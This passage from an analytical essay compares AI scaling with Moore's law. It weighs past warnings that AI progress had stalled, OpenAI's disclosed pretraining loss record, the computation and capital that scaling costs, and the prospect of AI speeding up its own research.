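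AI might do more than earlier tools because it could replace researchers as well as assist them. As a field grows, people have to learn more before they can contribute to it, and *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists this among the barriers to research. An AI model has to learn a field only once, and its owner can then run many copies. The chip industry took 43 years to increase its research effort 18-fold. A company with AI models capable of doing research might achieve the same increase by buying more computers.

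*From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automation could raise research output by far more than rising difficulty lowers it. But it says nobody yet knows whether automated research will first bring a dramatic rise in productivity, or whether AI research is already slowing down. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that 100 times as much research effort in a year would speed up research only about 30-fold, because of duplication and other losses. It adds that the losses may be smaller for AI, because the average ability of researchers tends to fall when companies hire many more people, but not when they run more copies of a model.

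Jones's slides include a formula for the long-run effect of automation on growth:

growth rate of ideas = n / (β − a)

where n is the growth rate of the population, and so of the number of researchers, and a is the share of research tasks that machines do. If n is 1% and β is 1, automating half of the tasks doubles the growth rate from 1% to 2%. As a approaches β, growth explodes. Jones sets this against the historical record, in which people have been automating work for 150 years while growth has slowed. Laboratories, computers and the web all automated parts of research, and none of them has reversed the slowdown.

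Testing each new process on real silicon also slows chip research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns in general terms that research needs physical experiments as well as thought. A wafer takes about three months to pass through an advanced factory, and engineers need many rounds of tests before a process is ready. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to processors. If half the time needed to develop a node is spent waiting for wafers, AI researchers who did all the thinking instantly would only double the pace. To go faster, they would have to run fewer tests or learn more from each one.

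## The same tests applied to AI scaling

In November 2024, days after several news outlets had reported that new AI models were improving less than their makers hoped, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, spoke about scaling laws at the company's Ignite conference. He said they are empirical observations rather than physical laws, and that they hold true, as Moore's law did for a long time. He thought some scepticism was healthy because it would push people to innovate.

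Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of large language models, had used the same comparison in March 2022 to argue the other side. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, his essay for the magazine Nautilus, he wrote that scaling laws might not hold forever, much like Moore's law, which had arguably begun to slow a decade earlier. Both men had the history right. Moore's law held for decades and then slowed, so either side can cite it, but neither man could use it to predict when scaling laws would stop holding.

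Dario Amodei relies on AI's own history instead. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that every few months the public either decides that AI is "hitting a wall" or gets excited about a breakthrough it expects to change everything, while capabilities have risen smoothly throughout. Amodei's company sells AI, so he has an interest in people believing this, but anyone can check the claim against the warnings.

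### The main warnings since 2022

Marcus gave no date in his essay, but he suggested that deep learning might already be approaching diminishing returns. He accepted that larger models predicted text better but doubted that they were gaining comprehension or becoming more truthful. A year later OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored around the top 10% on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom 10%. Read as a warning about capabilities in general, the essay was soon proved wrong. Marcus's doubts about reliability have held up better, since language models still state falsehoods with confidence. He also wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbolic methods such as ordinary programs, and current models do write and run programs as they work.

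A forecast about data was much more precise. In October 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that developers would use up the stock of high-quality text before 2026. They added that progress might slow unless models learned more from each word or somebody found new sources of data, so the warning came with possible remedies, as those in the chip industry's roadmap did. In 2024 the group moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved to be good training material. Developers also began to train models on text that other models had written.

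Nadella was answering reports about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar trouble at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start his own company, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued and that the field was back in an age of discovery.

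Within six weeks OpenAI announced o3, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. On ARC-AGI, a test of visual puzzles, o3 scored 76% and GPT-4o 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. People who had taken the reports to mean that AI was about to stall were proved wrong almost at once. But raising o3's score from 76% to 88% took 172 times as much computation.

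The shortest-lived warning came in early 2026. For each AI model it evaluates, the non-profit METR estimates the length of task the model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A team at the Wharton School fitted several curves to METR's data and projected that growth would flatten. According to *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the next model released exceeded the projection. The Wharton team had said it wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast.

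A formula shows why fits of this kind are so unreliable. An S-shaped curve with a ceiling L, a growth rate r and a midpoint at time t₀ is

y = L / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as L × e^(r(t − t₀)), which is exponential growth. Multiplying L by ten and moving the midpoint later by ln(10)/r leaves that early part unchanged. If task length doubles every four months, that delay is 4 × log₂(10), or about 13 months. Early data therefore can't distinguish a ceiling of 20 hours from a ceiling of 200 hours with a midpoint about a year later, so they can't rule out the lower ceiling, which was the Wharton team's point.

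| Warning | What would stop improving | When | Result so far | What got AI past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus, 2022 | Comprehension and truthfulness | Perhaps already | Failed on capabilities, partly right on reliability | Larger models, then reasoning training |
| Villalobos and colleagues, 2022 | Supply of high-quality text | Before 2026 | Progress continued, and they moved the date | Better filtering, text written by models |
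| Press reports, 2024 | Gains from new models | Already | Failed within weeks | Reasoning training |
| Sutskever, 2024 | Gains from enlarging pretraining | Already | Right at OpenAI for about a year, then failed | New pretraining research |
| Wharton team, 2026 | Growth in task length | Soon | Failed at the next model | Nothing out of the ordinary |

Sceptics of AI scaling have a poor record. Some of their warnings failed within weeks, whereas forecasts of the end of Moore's law often took a decade to fail. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability, and the highest score on it rose from 147 in April 2025 to 159 in March 2026, when the reports of late 2024 should have been coming true.

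The five rows are not independent tests, though, because three of them concern pretraining and its supply of text, and reasoning training kept AI improving through all three. The rows also record famous warnings, and warnings that look foolish are more likely to become famous. Optimists have missed dates as well. In March 2025 Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of all code within three to six months, but this had not happened across the industry by that September.

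New warnings keep coming. AI100, a Stanford study group, said in a November 2026 report that scaling is hitting limits, according to Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*. Under the half-rate rule used above for chips, nobody can give this warning a final score until 2031, but early evidence went against it. Twelve days after the report came out, OpenAI published figures showing that its pretraining was improving faster than at any time since 2022.

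### Was pretraining stuck in 2024 and 2025?

The figures come from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), in which Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use pretraining loss to agree on when to slow down for safety. He disclosed OpenAI's record to start the discussion. OpenAI tested its models on part of its internal code that it had kept out of their training.

The measure is log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token (a word or piece of a word). *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Since e^(−0.99) ≈ 0.37 and e^(−0.91) ≈ 0.40, the typical probability given to the actual next token rose from 37% to 40%. An unnamed model at about 0.76, or 47%,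 produced the mathematical results that OpenAI calls groundbreaking.

Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and from the shift to reasoning models. So, for a time, Sutskever's narrower claim was right about OpenAI, the company he had left.

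The exception was GPT-4.5, previously called Orion, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was larger and predicted text better, about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026, so enlarging the model had worked in the sense that scaling laws describe. But OpenAI charged 30 times as much for its input as for GPT-4o's, and withdrew the model from developers within five months. TSMC turned down ASML's newest lithography machine for a similar reason.

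When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited better pretraining for much of the gain and said he saw no walls. That makes OpenAI's flat stretch look more like one company's difficulty than a limit on the method.

### A detour, like several cores on a chip

The move to reasoning training resembles the chip industry's move to multicore processors. In both cases a familiar way to improve performance became too expensive, and engineers found another that customers valued. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) shows the size of the gain by comparing GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The best models have recently gained 16.6 points a year on Epoch AI's index, so the 22-point gap represents about 16 months of progress.

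Extra cores helped only with work that programmers could divide, and reasoning training may likewise help mostly with work that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight types of curve on four measures of capability. Progress had sped up on three of them, and the best fit used a separate line for reasoning models, which improved two to three times as fast as the others. Those three measures consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check and reward answers. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before the change, so the test might have missed one. Still, progress may have been slower on work that a machine can't grade, such as judging whether a business plan is sensible.

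Later training is also a large source of progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov fitted a line to 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal pretraining loss, capability rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (95% range: 35% to 75%) would therefore have continued if pretraining had not improved. Ivanov warns that the figure may not apply to the leading companies' closed models, especially if they had to rely on later training alone.

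The comparison with chips then fails, which should worry sceptics. Pretraining loss started falling again in 2026, whereas clock speed never resumed its old growth after the industry adopted multiple cores.

### OpenAI's loss record

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), METR's analysis of the record, plots the scores of models OpenAI has trained since GPT-3.5 against their release dates and fits two straight lines that meet at a bend. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes OpenAI's unreleased internal model.

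The exact ratio deserves little weight. OpenAI disclosed only 13 models, so the steeper line rests on a handful of releases within one year. The company admits that its sample of held-out code is small, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, which affects the score. Toby Ord, whose work on Lindy's law appears above, suspected that the shape of the graph was an artefact of measurement. He also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov's results on open models are some evidence against that objection, because his main result hardly changed when he measured loss on web pages or other text instead of code. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published twelve days after OpenAI's loss curve, includes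 Anthropic's own curve, which also falls over time.

The timing of publication may have created a selection effect. Companies rarely publish such data, and no leading company published its loss curve in 2025, when OpenAI's would have looked flat. Pachocki gave safety as his reason for publishing, and he may well have meant it, but outsiders still saw the curve only after it had turned downward.

A change of slope can also have more than one cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with a stock of computing power already available. On this reading, the steep stretch reflects a company catching up. The average rate from GPT-4 to the model at 0.76, over roughly three and a half years, was about 0.04 a year, twice the slow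 rate and about a quarter of the fast one.

The blogger nostalgebraist found a similar pattern in capability scores (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress sped up only once, so Anthropic's acceleration may be a late benefit of reasoning training rather than a sign that AI is now speeding up its own development. Both explanations are plausible, and more data from 2027 should help distinguish them from a lasting acceleration.

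Even the cautious reading refutes the claim that pretraining had run its course in 2024. But the new pace can't last long. If the loss kept falling by 0.156 a year from 0.76, it would reach zero in less than five years, which would mean predicting every token of unseen code with certainty. Some of that code is unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero, and OpenAI doesn't know where it is. Even at half the present pace, the loss would fall to 0.37 in five years. If the floor is at or above 0.37, anyone who predicts today that the trend will slow by more than half within five years is certain to be right.

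That would be a wall in the loss but might not be one in anything people care about. Small improvements in prediction could bring large gains in ability, or hardly any. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), but Aubard notes that he doesn't know which ones.

### What a cut in loss costs

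OpenAI's graph shows loss against time, and Raschka would have liked to see it against the amount of computation used in training, as in a scaling law. In 2020 Kaplan, Amodei and their colleagues, then at OpenAI, found that when data and model size keep pace,

loss = k × C^(−0.05)

where C is the computation used in training and k is a constant. To multiply the loss by some fraction, a developer has to multiply computation by that fraction to the power of −20. Cutting the loss by 5% therefore takes 0.95^(−20), or about 2.8 times the computation. Halving it takes 2²⁰, or about a million times.

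Equal cuts in loss require gradually larger multiples of computation. Starting from a loss of 1.00, the first cut of 0.05 takes 2.8 times the original computation. The fifth, from 0.80 to 0.75, takes 3.6 times the computation needed to reach 0.80, which is 315 times the original amount. The multiples would be larger if the loss had a floor that more computation could not lower. With a floor of 0.5 and the same exponent applied to the rest of the loss, the fifth cut would take 38 times the computation needed to reach 0.80. Researchers who allow for a floor usually find a larger exponent, which offsets part of this increase.

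The 2026 figures also look odd under this formula. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year requires about 1.6 times the computation, while a fall of 0.156 requires about 45 times. No company expands its data centres 45-fold in a year. Unless code follows a much steeper law than text did in 2020, OpenAI must have found better methods or data, or moved computers to pretraining from other uses.

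AI scaling is a different kind of trend from Moore's law. In the chip industry's best decades, a customer could buy twice as many transistors every couple of years for about the same money. Scaling laws don't predict any such fall in price, and somebody has to pay for the extra computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Since the price of computation falls by about a third each year, fourfold growth means spending about 2.7 times as much annually. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for less than 30% of that growth and larger budgets for the rest.

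At the start of 2026, Amazon planned about $200 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta $115 billion to $135 billion. Their combined plans are about 70% above the $295 billion they spent in 2025, and spending rose at a similar rate the year before. The totals include warehouses and other non-AI spending, but data centres account for most of the increase. If their spending kept growing by 70% a year, within eight years these three companies would be spending more per year than the American economy now produces.

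In the simple model of when companies stop paying, the warning sign was a rise in the cost of a step as a share of revenue. TSMC's capital spending fell as a share of its revenue over the past decade. Meta's rose from 24% in 2024 to 36% in 2025, and its plan for 2026 implied a further rise. A company that expects AI to bring in much more money later can sustain that for a few years, but not indefinitely.

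### Four limits and many routes

A developer who wants to keep scaling needs electricity, chips and data as well as money, all at the same time. Suppose each has a 10% chance of running short in the next two years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, even though a warning about any one of them would probably be wrong. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI thought that electricity would be the tightest physical limit, followed by chips and then data. They still thought a training run about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be feasible by 2030.

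Data may matter more than that order implies. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of the best public training methods and the best public collections of text from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times the computation, and better models had the same effect as 3.7 times. If data stopped improving, pretraining would lose its main source of efficiency gains. Patel and Han stress that they have no active reason to expect this, and that they didn't test text written by models. Their experiments were also tiny. Large models can handle mediocre text that would overwhelm a small one, and much of the value of better model designs is that they make large training runs possible.

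Unlike inputs, which are all needed, routes to improvement can substitute for one another. Developers can enlarge pretraining, improve the data, do more reinforcement learning, let models think for longer, or design better algorithms, and AI keeps improving as long as one of these works well enough. If four routes each had an independent, even chance of failing in some period, all four would fail together only about 6% of the time. This is the strongest reason to think that the comparison with chips understates AI's prospects. Chipmakers depended for decades on making one kind of switch smaller, whereas AI developers changed routes within months in 2024, without waiting for a new kind of factory.

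Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* takes this argument further. It predicts that if language models stopped improving with scale, companies would spend a few confused months trying the alternatives they already had, and then progress would resume from where it left off. The data centres would already exist, so companies could use a new method at full size without years of building. The essay also uses Lindy's law to estimate when a new method might arrive. Because the transformer, the design behind today's language models, is nine years old, the law gives a 25% chance of something equally important within three years.

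The airspeed record is a reason for doubt, since no new kind of engine took over when the last one reached its limit. Alternatives that look promising in a laboratory often fail, as the LessWrong essay's author learned about new kinds of computer memory. It is also doubtful that the routes are independent, because nearly all of them need large amounts of computation. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of an algorithm that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If discoveries follow this pattern, a shortage of computation would slow progress in algorithms too. Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, given how companies are likely to measure their progress, but he wants them to publish the data that would settle the question.

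### AI that does AI research

Faster computers helped engineers design better transistors, but never did so unaided. AI models already do part of the work of improving AI. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Anthropic reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents have more than doubled what an individual researcher there gets done. Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

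If this continues, the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which slowed the chip industry, might matter much less. No previous technology trend is a good precedent for this, so a forecaster who relies on base rates could miss it.

However, more research effort doesn't translate directly into faster progress, and OpenAI expects the overall pace to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments. Outside estimates put the largest training runs at three to four months (gw), about as long as a wafer takes to pass through a factory. By Amdahl's law, that wait also limits how much speeding up the other steps can help. Not every successful forecaster of exponential trends expects AI to take off by improving itself. Ramez Naam, who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power early on, sets out a sceptic's view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026).

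### The case that chips flatter AI

People who cite Moore's law in support of AI scaling are relying on the record of a much older trend. By Lindy's law, AI scaling had a 22% chance of ending within two years, based on its age alone. Chip sales also funded Moore's law for most of its history, since each generation of chips was cheaper per transistor and found more buyers. But each generation of AI models has cost more to develop than the last, and investors have covered much of the difference.

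Marcus now relies mainly on the economic argument. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), he cites a report that the Claude 5.5 family of models cost $10 billion to develop, and points to falling prices, strong competition and elusive profits. He concedes that one can argue reliability is improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions companies are investing. This is a better argument than the one he made in 2022, because it identifies something that scaling visibly depends on. GPT-4.5 has already shown how an economic limit could work in practice, since OpenAI stopped selling it even though it was better than earlier models.

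Like earlier warnings, Marcus's suggestion that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud doesn't specify when. He first made it in August 2023, and investment has multiplied since then. A testable version would be that capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet and Meta will grow at less than half its recent rate over the five years after 2026. That prediction is quite likely to come true, but it would be correct even if the three companies were together spending $1.8 trillion in 2031.
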